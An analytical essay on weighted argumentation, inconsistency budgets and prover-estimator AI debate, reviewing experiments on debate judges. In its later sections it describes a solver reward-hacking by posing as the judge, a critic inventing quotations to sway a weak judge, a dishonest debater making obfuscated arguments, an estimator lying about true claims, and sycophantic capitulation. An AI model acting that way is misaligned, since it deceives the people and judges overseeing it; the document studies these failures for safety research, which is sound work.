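In the bridge dispute, a budget of 2 lets a judge disregard a misspelt name and an old photograph, but that number means very little until somebody explains what one unit of weight stands for. Dunne and colleagues assume only that weights are positive real numbers and that a reasoner may add them up, although the second assumption is stronger than it looks. They don't insist on one interpretation of the weights, but discuss three and stress that there are others. A weight may count the votes for an attack, measure how far two arguments contradict each other, or rank attacks of different types.

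### Votes

On the first reading, the weight of an attack is the number or share of people who support it. Coste-Marquis and colleagues call this perhaps the most natural interpretation, because the weighted graph then combines the graphs that each member of a group would draw. The budget β is then the number of votes the reasoner is prepared to overrule.

Dunne and colleagues apply this reading to the Condorcet paradox, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Each option is an argument, and it attacks each rival with a weight equal to the share of voters who prefer it to that rival. Suppose the votes go as follows:

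| Contest | Winner's attack | Loser's attack |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A on B, 0.6 | B on A, 0.4 |
| B against C | B on C, 0.8 | C on B, 0.2 |
| C against A | C on A, 0.7 | A on C, 0.3 |

Every option has attackers, so the grounded extension is empty. To accept anything, the reasoner must delete every attack on at least one option. The deleted weights total 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 for B, 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 for A, and 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 for C. At β = 0.8 the β-grounded extensions are therefore ∅ and {B}, and at β = 1.1 they also include {A} and {C}. At β = 1.2 the reasoner can delete both attacks between A and B, along with C's attack on B, and so accept A and B together, although the voters can have only one of them.

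When the budget is a sum, the option that needs the smallest budget is the one with the fewest votes against it across all its contests. If every voter ranks the options, that option also wins the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each rival below it on each ballot. If the budget uses the maximum instead, B needs 0.6, A needs 0.7 and C needs 0.8. Picking the lowest of these is the Kramer–Simpson rule, which elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Both rules choose B here, but they can disagree in other elections, so picking an aggregation function also means picking a voting rule.

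The votes in this example can't all come from consistent rankings. A voter who ranks the three options can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so if every voter ranked them, the winning shares would add up to at most 2. They add up to 2.1, so at least a tenth of the voters must have cyclic preferences. This doesn't affect the budgets.

Dunne and colleagues then add a fourth option, D, which the voters compare only with B and C. Suppose 70% prefer C to D and 80% prefer D to B. Leaving D unattacked now takes a budget of 0.9, against 1.1 for A, 1.4 for C and 1.6 for B. B, which needed the smallest budget before D was added, now needs the largest. D's budget is low partly because the voters didn't compare D with A, which would have added to the budgets for both. When the reasoner sums the weights, an option can look good because few people have examined it, and so can a claim that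 has attracted few objections.

A bigger problem for a debate judge is that votes measure agreement, not importance. Suppose all ten engineers on a panel think the old photograph counts slightly against the bridge claim, while only six think the cracked beam counts against it at all. The photograph's attack then weighs 10 and the crack's weighs 6. The panel could avoid this by voting instead on whether each objection would be enough on its own to reject the claim. The photograph might then get no votes and drop out of the graph.

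### Degrees of contradiction

The second reading uses the logical measure from the earlier example, where an attack had weight 1/3 if it denied one of A₁'s premises a, b and c, and weight 1 if it denied all three. These weights are calculated from the arguments, so nobody has to judge how strong each attack is.

These scores can be added only when the attackers deny different premises. If three objectors deny a, b and c respectively, each attack scores 1/3 and the total is 1, the same as for a single attack that denies all three. If all three deny c, the total is still 1, although they contradict only a third of the premises. Taking the maximum instead would give 1/3 in both cases, which is right when they all deny c but too low when they deny different premises.

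Here the reasoner can get both cases right by joining the objectors' claims into a single statement and measuring how far that statement is from A₁'s premises. The distance is 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. This works only if the objectors don't contradict one another, and the reasoner must know what they said as well as how much each attack weighs.

The measure has a worse problem with general claims. Dunne and colleagues suggest that, for a claim that all n objects of some kind have a property, an attack from a single exception might weigh 1/n. Suppose somebody claims that all 200 beams in a bridge are sound, and an inspector finds one that is not. The attack weighs 1/200, so a budget of 0.005 is enough to keep the false claim. The low weight would make sense if the claim meant that nearly all the beams are sound, but it would still be a poor guide to whether the bridge can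 carry a lorry, since that may depend on the one bad beam.

### Rankings and expected losses

On the third reading, weights rank attacks that differ in kind or come from different people. Dunne and colleagues adapt an example with three rival diagnoses. The first requires symptoms x, y and z, the second x, w and z, and the third only x and z. The patient shows w and z strongly and the other two weakly. The second diagnosis therefore has strong evidence for two of its three symptoms, the first for one of three, and the third for one of two. Dividing the second diagnosis's proportion by each rival's gives its attack on the first a weight of 2 and its attack on the third a weight of about 1.3. A doctor could similarly weight attacks by the cost or side effects of the treatments, and scale each criterion by its importance.

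They add that only the relative weights matter in this reading, which could mean their ratios or just their order. If the ratios matter, a budget can still use the sum, because multiplying every weight and β by ten doesn't change which deletions the budget allows. If only the order matters, the sum has no fixed meaning. In the bridge dispute, weights of 1, 1 and 6 for the misspelling, the photograph and the crack give the same order as 1, 1 and 1.5, but the two petty objections together outweigh the crack only in the second case.

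Even the ratios in the diagnosis example are awkward to add. Two equally supported diagnoses would attack each other with weight 1, the ratio of their support, so disregarding two such attacks would use as much of the budget as disregarding one attack from a diagnosis with twice its rival's support.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues describe weights that are closer to a pure ranking, such as giving an attack based on law more weight than one based on custom. As with the judge who sorts objections into minor, moderate and serious, the maximum is the safer choice for combining them, because relabelling the grades doesn't change the result as long as β is relabelled in the same way.

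The bypass example suggests a fourth reading, in which the weights are expected losses and β is the expected loss that the reasoner is willing to ignore. Adding weights is easier to justify on this reading than when they come from any ranking. Two faults that each have a 10% chance of costing £1,000 have a combined expected cost of £200, whether or not they tend to occur together.

This holds only if the losses add up. In the bypass example, the combined loss is slightly less than the sum, because a patient who dies within a week loses nothing further from impaired heart function. With the ten loose bolts, the combined loss is greater than the sum, since each is nearly harmless alone but together they bring down the bridge.

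### Counting conflicting cases

Weights can also come from counts of cases in a dataset. In *An examination of the effect of the inconsistency budget*, Vilone and Longo (2023) use these counts to explain neural networks. They trained a network on each of five public datasets: Adult, Avila, Bank, Credit Card Default and Letter Recognition. They then extracted if-then rules from each network and treated each rule as an argument, with conflicting rules attacking each other.

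The weight of an attack depends on the cases to which both rules apply. On the natural reading of their description, it is the difference between how many of those cases support each rule. If 90 cases support one rule and 10 support its rival, the attack weighs 80. An even split would give a weight of zero, so the weakest attacks are those between closely matched rules. They are weak because the data give little guidance on which rule to prefer, not because the objections are trivial like the misspelt name.

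Vilone and Longo removed the weakest attacks with budgets from 10% to 90%, and used the remaining graph to decide which rules to follow. They scored each rule with a version of the categoriser that doesn't use attack weights, so they used the weights only to choose which attacks to remove. They then grouped the top-scoring rules by conclusion and followed the largest group.

They judged the results by eight measures, including the number and length of the rules, how often the predictions were correct, how faithfully they matched the network's, and how robust they were. The budget made little difference. Completeness and the share of output classes covered stayed at 100% throughout. Some of the other measures changed on some datasets once the budget passed 50%, where the number of deleted attacks rose sharply. Vilone and Longo think they tested too few models and datasets to draw firm conclusions.

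The paper doesn't say what the percentages are percentages of. The sharp rise suggests that the limit applies to each attack's weight, as under the maximum, rather than to the total. With a limit on the total, a reasoner who deletes the weakest attacks first uses at least as much of the budget on each deletion as on the one before, so the number of deletions should rise more slowly as the budget grows. Vilone and Longo also mention a "threshold for the strength of such attacks", which fits a separate limit on each attack.

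The experiment is weak evidence about tolerance in a debate. At low budgets there were few deletions, so there was little effect to measure. At high budgets the measures show whether the rules still predicted well, but not whether the deleted attacks deserved to be disregarded.

### Weighing the facts in a moral dilemma

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* assigns weights to facts about a situation and calculates the attack weights from them. The designers deliberately give no weights to the ethical principles, so the program has no built-in ranking of a patient's freedom against the patient's health.

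One example is a care robot whose patient refuses to take medicine. The principle of beneficence favours persuading the patient to take it, and autonomy favours respecting the refusal. The risk of physical harm has weight 0.7 and the patient's reluctance has weight 0.9. The software uses whole numbers, so these become 7 and 9.

An attack gets the lowest weight among the facts that the attacking argument uses. The attack on autonomy is roughly that the patient is at risk, so beneficence requires giving the medicine, but the patient refuses it. This uses both the risk and the refusal, so the attack gets the lower of their weights, 7. The attack on beneficence starts from the refusal and uses the same two facts, so it also weighs 7.

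With a budget of zero, the program finds two extensions, one for each principle. With a budget of 7, it also finds a third, which keeps both principles by discarding both attacks. The program uses the maximum weight of the discarded attacks, not their sum as in the paper's introductory example, so the two attacks together count as 7 rather than 14. The third extension supports both giving and withholding the medicine, but the robot cannot do both.

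Unlike in the house dispute, the budget can't help choose between the principles, because the two attacks weigh the same. The paper therefore compares the two actions. Giving the medicine has weight 7 because of the risk, and withholding it has weight 9 because of the refusal, so the paper slightly favours withholding it. A human operator may overrule this suggestion.

The recommendation depends on treating a risk of 0.7 and a reluctance of 0.9 as amounts of the same thing. It also depends on the 0.7 itself, which the paper assumes for the example. An earlier passage gives a risk rating of 95% to a patient with the same severity of illness (90%) and reduction in mental capacity (80%). With that rating, giving the medicine would have a weight of 0.95 against 0.9, and the recommendation would reverse.

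The designers chose the minimum and maximum largely because their inputs are fuzzy ratings, which are numbers for vague descriptions such as "high risk". The choice is sensible because both functions depend only on the order of the weights. But the example is fragile because that order has to be right across different kinds of fact.

### Ratings from a language model

A debate keeps producing new arguments, so its judge will rarely have a dataset of past cases or a panel of voters to get weights from. The judge could rate each attack directly or ask a language model to do it. Comparing the model's ratings with human ones would be a useful check, but for some kinds of budget the ratings must agree on more than the order of the attacks.

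Suppose engineers rate the attacks from the misspelling, the photograph and the crack at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, and a model rates them at 0.35, 0.35 and 0.6. A test that compares only rankings would find perfect agreement. Yet the two petty objections add up to 0.2 on the engineers' ratings and 0.7 on the model's, which is more than the crack's 0.6. If the judge takes the maximum instead of the sum, the crack outweighs the petty objections on both sets of ratings. Even then, a limit β of 0.2 that suits the engineers' ratings would be too low for the judge to disregard either petty objection on the model's, so the judge has to set β for each scorer.

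The judge can also test whether adding the ratings is justified by asking for a single rating of several objections together. Ten spelling mistakes should get a joint rating close to that of one mistake, while ten loose bolts should get a far higher rating than one loose bolt. But ten objections form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the opponent would still have to point out the groups that matter.

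## Stability in prover-estimator debate

The budgets, scores and weighted defences all need someone to set the strength of each attack. The AI debate protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has a tolerance parameter but no attack weights. In this protocol, one debater gives a probability for each step in the other's argument. The guarantee that true claims win holds only if small errors in these probabilities have a limited effect on the conclusion, a property called stability.

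### A flaw that neither side can find

In an ordinary recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent challenges one of them, and the debater splits that one in turn, until the judge can check what is left. This works only if the opponent can tell which subclaim is wrong, and Barnes and Christiano's human debaters sometimes could not. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which splits an easy question into hard subclaims so that both sides know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it.

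Suppose a debate is about whether a very large number is prime, and the number is in fact the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, without finding a factor. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible values of the number's smaller factor into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten subclaims is false. To find it, the opponent would have to factor the number, which is so hard that a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty. If the opponent guesses, it has a one in ten chance of picking the right range, and the same chance again each time the debater subdivides, so its chance of catching the lie after six rounds is one in a million.

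*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), by the same three researchers, describes an earlier protocol that avoids the problem by not using recursion. The debaters must therefore write out the whole argument in a form a human could check. For a large program, they would have to document why every piece of the code works.

### How the debate runs

The new protocol keeps the recursion but gives the two sides different roles. The prover argues for an answer, and the estimator only states probabilities.

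1. The prover says whether the claim is true or false. The estimator gives a probability that it is true, and a random draw with that probability produces a provisional verdict. The prover gets a small opening payment if the verdict matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims. A known rule, M, gives the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
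3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, which may depend on the answers drawn for the earlier ones. Another random draw settles each answer.
4. M turns the drawn answers into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the prover said "too low", it earns the verdict minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse, and if it said "about right", nothing.
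5. The prover picks a subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is wrong. This becomes the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. When the claim is simple enough, the judge rules on it directly. The prover again earns the difference between the ruling and the estimator's probability, if it predicted the direction correctly.

Whatever the prover earns, the estimator loses. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so the judge's ruling counts most.

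The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. In the prime number example, it first gives a probability near zero. It then gives each range a 90% chance of being free of factors and says that exactly one range contains a factor, which is consistent with its first estimate. If the prover picks a range and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The prover could do better only if it knew which range contained the factor.

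### What stability requires

In the body of the paper, the definition has two parameters, ε and ρ. Let pᵢ be the correct probability for subclaim i, which is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, and let qᵢ be the estimator's. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if

|pᵢ − qᵢ| < ε for every i ⇒ |P(M = 1 under p) − P(M = 1 under q)| < ρε

Because ρ is between 0 and 1, the error in the conclusion has to be smaller than the errors in the steps. The blog post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives an informal version, in which someone who is 90% sure of each subclaim should be, say, 95% sure of the main claim.

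This definition is too easy for an argument to meet, because it limits the estimator's error on each subclaim whatever the earlier draws were. An estimator that treats the other tests as wrong whenever the first is wrong breaks that limit, but it may still be nearly right about each test on average. The completeness proof in the paper's appendix therefore uses a stricter condition, ρ-stability. It requires that if the estimator's overall probability for each subclaim is off by at most e, its implied probability for the claim is off by at most ρe, however the errors occur together.

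Under this condition ρ can't be less than 1. For any set of wrong answers that would change the verdict, if the estimator gives probability e to all of them being wrong at once, each subclaim is off by at most e, but so is the conclusion. It is therefore more useful to measure how far an argument's ρ exceeds 1.

Two arguments could support the claim that the bridge can carry the lorry. The first uses five load tests, and the bridge is safe if at least three of them are right. The second lists ten parts that must all hold. Suppose every test is right and every part holds, but the estimator is only 95% sure of each.

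| | Five tests, three needed | Ten parts, all needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error in each subclaim | 5% | 5% |
| Error in the claim, if the errors are independent | 0.1% | 40% |
| Largest possible error in the claim | 8.3% | 50% |
| ρ | 5/3 | 10 |

In the worst case for the tests, the estimator assigns a probability of 1/12 to three of the five being wrong together. In the worst case for the parts, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to exactly one part failing. The two arguments are equally correct, but the errors in the second add up.

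### Why true claims need it

In the next example, the estimator has a reason to lie. The claim is true, and the judge can check each test or part directly. The stakes double from 1/4 for the opening payment to 1/2 for the comparison in step 4 and 1 for the judge's ruling. Against an honest estimator, an honest prover earns only the opening payment of 1/4.

A dishonest estimator opens with a probability of 0.4, which cuts the average opening payment to 0.1. If it then tells the truth about the subclaims, the verdict is 1, and the prover, having said "too low", earns half of 0.6, or 0.3, for a total of 0.4, so the lie backfires. To avoid this, the estimator must also misstate its probabilities for the subclaims so that they imply 0.4.

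With the five tests, this requires large errors. At least three tests must be wrong 60% of the time, so on average at least 1.8 tests are wrong, or 0.36 per test. With the ten parts, the estimator can give each part a 91% chance of holding, since 0.91^10 is about 0.4.

| Prover's average earnings | Five tests | Ten parts |
|---|---|---|
| Opening payment | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comparison with the opening estimate | 0 | 0 |
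| Judge's ruling on one subclaim | at least 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Total | at least 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Total against an honest estimator | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the unstable argument, the estimator gains by lying about a true claim. It spreads the lie over the parts, misstating each so slightly that the judge's ruling on any one of them barely lowers its reward.

Raising the stakes tenfold each round, to match ρ = 10, would make the lie unprofitable again, but the opening reward would then be only 0.01. In general, an honest prover can count on a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. With d = 5, that is 1/64 for ρ = 2 and one millionth for ρ = 10. The protocol can handle an unstable argument in principle, but the reward for honesty becomes too small to train on.

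The main theorem has two halves. Completeness says that if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable, the honest prover earns this amount against any estimator, however much computing power the estimator has. Soundness says that for every prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, that keeps the prover's average earnings to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

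where η is a margin that a larger estimator can make smaller. A prover that is right on 70% of questions therefore earns about 70% of what full honesty would bring. In the body of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose the number and size of the splits so that the honest payment is roughly 1/n for a question of length n.

### Why false claims don't win without it

Soundness doesn't require a stable argument, because the estimator only has to give the subclaims probabilities that the prover can't tell from the correct ones. A dishonest prover may choose an argument whose conclusion changes with tiny errors in those probabilities, but it is still rewarded only for predicting which way the estimator is wrong.

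The guarantee has limits that matter for safety. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting the errors the prover could exploit, and each correction uses the true answers. Nobody can run this procedure on a question too hard to answer, so the proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but not how to train one. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(2q) for q subclaims, which is over a million when q is 10.

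The estimator must also have access to the prover's abilities. When a commenter on the blog post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving replied that the protocol needs some guarantee that the estimator knows what the prover knows. He expects this to fail if the prover is a much stronger model. The judge's rulings at the bottom of the debate must also be right, since a prover could steer it towards questions on which people are reliably mistaken.

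### Making an argument stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that some unstable arguments can be made stable with enough evidence. They replace each question for the judge with a vote over several pieces of evidence. If each piece is very likely to be right, even given the others, the vote is rarely wrong and the argument as a whole becomes stable. For the ten parts, this would mean several separate inspections of each part.

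Here safety does depend on the assumption that the evidence is independent, which the protocol can't check. Suppose five inspectors all used the same faulty gauge on a cracked pin. An honest prover can defend the claim that most inspections found the pin sound, because it is true, but the bridge is still unsafe. The debate has correctly answered a question about the inspections, which no longer matches the original question of whether the bridge is safe.

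The same difficulty arises in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company won't sabotage the work. The sketch's standard of truth is an imaginary debate that follows every possible argument and counterargument to the end. Real training would only approximate this debate, so the developer has to show that small changes in the input probabilities wouldn't change the debate's outcome. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to support that claim and leave the space for its evidence blank.

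If stability fails, they expect the protocol to return no answer, which would make it less useful but not unsafe. The theorem supports a weaker claim. In the published protocol, the prover always answers true or false, and its earnings are informative only as an average over many questions. A developer who sees low average earnings can conclude that training has failed, but can't tell which individual answers to discard. The developer would need an additional rule to get a refusal on each unstable question.

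Buhl and colleagues list removing the stability requirement as an open problem. One option is to aim for honesty rather than correct answers. Another is to replace an unstable computation with a stable one. The developer must then show that the two give nearly the same results, which is not true in the example of the inspectors with the faulty gauge.

### Replies and a first test

Beth Barnes, whose work on debate had identified obfuscated arguments, praised the mathematics in a reply to the blog post but doubted that it should change many minds about the problem. She had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness. Anyone can reject the dishonest ones by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but that also rejects honest arguments that look the same. She doesn't think the protocol solves her original examples.

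The prime number example illustrates her point. If the number is prime, an honest prover could offer the same argument about ten ranges, and this time every subclaim would be true. But the argument needs all ten, so an estimator can easily cast doubt on it, just as with the ten parts of the bridge. Barnes concluded that the definition then in use excluded any argument whose errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. Under ρ-stability such arguments are allowed but resource-intensive, so most of her objection still applies. How often honest debaters can find a stable argument instead is an empirical question, as Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge.

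In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama language models with one, three and eight billion parameters to use the protocol on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better. Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and in a sample debate the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to one half.

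Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn, rather than the size of the models, but their results don't establish this. The smallest prover hardly changed during training, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a trained prover would do, and they list small models and shallow debates among the limitations. They didn't test obfuscated arguments. To reflect the stability requirement, they took a majority vote over several checks by a language model at the last step. This may steady the final ruling, but it can't make the argument leading up to it stable, and the checks may share the same mistakes.

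### Stability and a budget

An argument must be stable before it can win, whereas an inconsistency budget lets the reasoner disregard an objection that has already succeeded. The difference matters most when a small error is fatal. Suppose a pin, one of the bridge's ten parts, has cracked, and the bridge will fall. An opponent points this out, and nobody can answer. If whoever draws the graph gives the attack a weight of 1 because it concerns a single pin, a judge with a budget of β = 2 disregards it and accepts a false claim.

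In prover-estimator debate, an estimator that knows about the pin gives it a probability near zero. The rule M requires all ten parts, so the probability of the whole claim is also near zero, and the judge confirms this by inspecting the pin. If both sides know only that some part has cracked, the estimator can spread its doubt over all ten, as it did with the prime number. The prover gains nothing from the false claim in either case. However, a sound bridge is harder to defend with the same argument, because the estimator can profit from unjustified doubt. A budget doesn't cause this problem, because the sound bridge faces no objection to disregard.

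A small error is also a different thing in each method. In stability it is a small shift in probability, whose effect depends on M, while in a budget it is an attack of low weight, and somebody has to decide the weight. A judge who gives the cracked pin a weight of 8 because of its consequences will reject the claim at β = 2. Stability can similarly give the wrong result if M is wrong. In the theory M is fixed and correct, but in an ordinary debate a prover might say that the bridge is safe if most of its parts hold. That argument is stable, and one cracked pin doesn't affect it, so somebody still has to check that the subclaims support the claim.

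Sceptical acceptance, which gave the case for bypass surgery its safety margin, is the budget rule most similar to stability. Both tests check whether a conclusion that already stands would survive small changes, and neither can reinstate the bridge claim once O1, the misspelt name, has defeated it.

O1 would probably never defeat the claim in prover-estimator debate, for a different reason. The estimator can only doubt subclaims that the prover has put forward. If the prover relies on the load tests and never claims that the report spells every name correctly, the misspelling isn't evidence against any subclaim.

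## What experiments show about judges and weak objections

Dung's procedure rejects the bridge claim because of a misspelt name, but a person who read the same debate probably wouldn't. A debate judge needs a tolerance for weak attacks only if real judges make this kind of mistake. A wrong verdict on the bridge could come from any of three errors:

- **Wording:** the judge rejects the claim because the objection about the old photograph is long and full of engineering jargon, but would have dismissed a plain version of it.
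- **Irrelevance:** the judge understands that the report only misspells a name, and still rejects the claim for that reason.
- **A missed objection:** nobody has replaced the cracked beam, and the judge accepts the claim anyway.

A tolerance rule is meant to let a judge disregard irrelevant objections. Experiments on judges mostly measure the effect of wording or the accuracy of the final verdict, so they provide only indirect evidence about the rule.

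### The same evidence in different words

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording by having language models debate four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68. In a manipulated debate, one side used technical jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an order of presentation meant to anchor the judge on early information. The side making the true accusation used each device as often as the side making the false one. The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

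On average, a manipulation raised the share of judges who chose the side using it by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Switching the manipulation from one side to the other would therefore change each side's share by about 17 points. All four types of manipulation raised the share, by between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

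These figures may overstate what wording alone can do. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not expose a fallacy or explain the jargon. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason. Adding jargon tests wording most directly, and its effect was 7.2 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 17.8.

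Only 30% of judges could identify which side had used a manipulation. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but they were asked about it after giving their verdict, so judges who already disbelieved a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% of the time when it came second. The speaking order never changed within a story, so this gap could reflect a difference between two pairs of stories rather than an effect of the order.

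Liu and colleagues did not vary how much an objection mattered, so they did not measure how irrelevant objections affect judges. The nearest evidence comes from the judges' written explanations. Judges who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, though careful readers may be more likely both to focus on physical evidence and to be right.

### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

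Carro and colleagues asked human judges for an answer before and after a debate, so their results show changes in both directions. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser arguing for one statement, whether or not it was true.

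The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| What the judges read | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| A debate, main group | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| A debate, two groups who later discussed it | 21 of 119 | 39 of 113 |
| A single adviser | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

Across the debate groups, 16% of the people who started with the right answer gave it up, compared with 44% of those who heard from a single adviser. Among people who started with the wrong answer, 35% in the debate groups switched to the right one, compared with 41% with a single adviser. An opponent seems to protect right answers, although the share of people who gave one up ranged from 11% in the main debate group to 26% in one of the others. Keeping a wrong answer was the more common failure in the debate groups, where 109 of the 167 people who started wrong stayed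 wrong after reading the case for the right answer.

Language models did less well as judges. Without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that change could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A drop that large means Gemma abandoned at least a third of its initially correct answers.

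None of these figures shows why a judge changed sides. Confident wording, a side issue or a convincing falsehood could each have persuaded the judge. In one sample debate, the question is whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flight in the 1970s or only funded research. The debater defending the false statement argues that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Supersonic aircraft did exist, so the objection fails, but it would be strong if its premise were true. A judge who believes it makes a fourth kind of error by accepting an objection that is false but entirely relevant.

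### A critic that earns its reward by finding fault

Petty objections appear more directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model practises a task and is rewarded according to another model's verdicts. Reward hacking occurs when the first model learns to win good verdicts without doing the task well.

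Kenton and colleagues had a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solve competition-style maths problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the final answer was right. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the Flash-class model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell. They used the answer key only to measure the results, except in a separate comparison run that trained on it.

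In the baseline, the solver soon learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline. Training on the answer key gave 77.3%.

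One of the critic's two main strategies was to quibble about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and these quibbles occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority. This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring whether irrelevant objections sway the judge. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws did not stop the quibbling, because the critic still earned more reward for finding fault.

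The critic's other strategy was to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, and the judge found this convincing, despite being told to rule only on the final answer. A skipped step may be where the mistake lies when the answer is wrong, but when the answer is right, it is a true objection that should not change the verdict, much like the misspelt name. Kenton and colleagues describe these objections but do not count how many right answers they defeated.

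Kenton and colleagues found a different problem with a weaker judge. They switched off its hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, often in bold type and capitals, and easily swayed the judge. Bold type and capitals affect only presentation, but misreading the question would be a serious flaw, so the judge's main error was to believe a false objection.

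Letting the solver reply partly made up for this. With a rebuttal turn, the weakened judge produced almost the same solver accuracy as the ordinary judge without one. The solver's replies also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, the extra turn showed no benefit.

Kenton and colleagues scored the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one both lower the score, so it doesn't show how often each error occurred. The results depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. In a similar experiment with easier problems, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues found that the critic learned to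 exploit the judge with spurious objections.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports separately how often judges accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones. The researchers tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and compared debate with a solver defending its own answer unopposed. They did not train the critic, which was free to agree with the solver. In three pairs, the critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same.

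The other two pairs gained nothing, and their judges did less checking with a critic present. When the judge gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. The critics in these two pairs were also no better than their judges at spotting wrong answers, so it is unclear how much extra checking would have helped.

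When the critics in this study were wrong, they had usually approved a bad answer rather than invented a fault. Unlike in the maths experiment, nobody rewarded them for finding fault. The judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases.

### Challenges that give no reason

The weakest possible objection has no content. Researchers who study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, test how models respond to such an objection by asking something like "Are you sure?" after a model answers. These tests show whether a model changes its answer without evidence, although the conversations are not debates.

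In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model gave up 43.2% of its initially right answers under pushback, and a Llama model gave up 51.4%. The models usually switched to a wrong answer. In 1.4% of cases for Qwen and 8.2% for Llama, the model withdrew its answer without committing to another.

These rates cover only right answers. *Who Flips?* (2026), which challenges models with arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, has the same limitation. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on such a test but would be useless as a judge. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares losses with recoveries. However, its automatic grader marked as wrong 14 responses that a person read as right, and an error like this after a challenge makes it look as if the model gave way.

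Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models with about 760,000 replayed conversations. They ran each conversation with and without the user's challenge and subtracted the changes that happened without it. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer without stating a view. Claude Haiku 4.5 was moved more by the mild questioning (21.7 points) than by the opposite view (13.1 points). A judge that passes a test with one kind of challenge may therefore fail with another.

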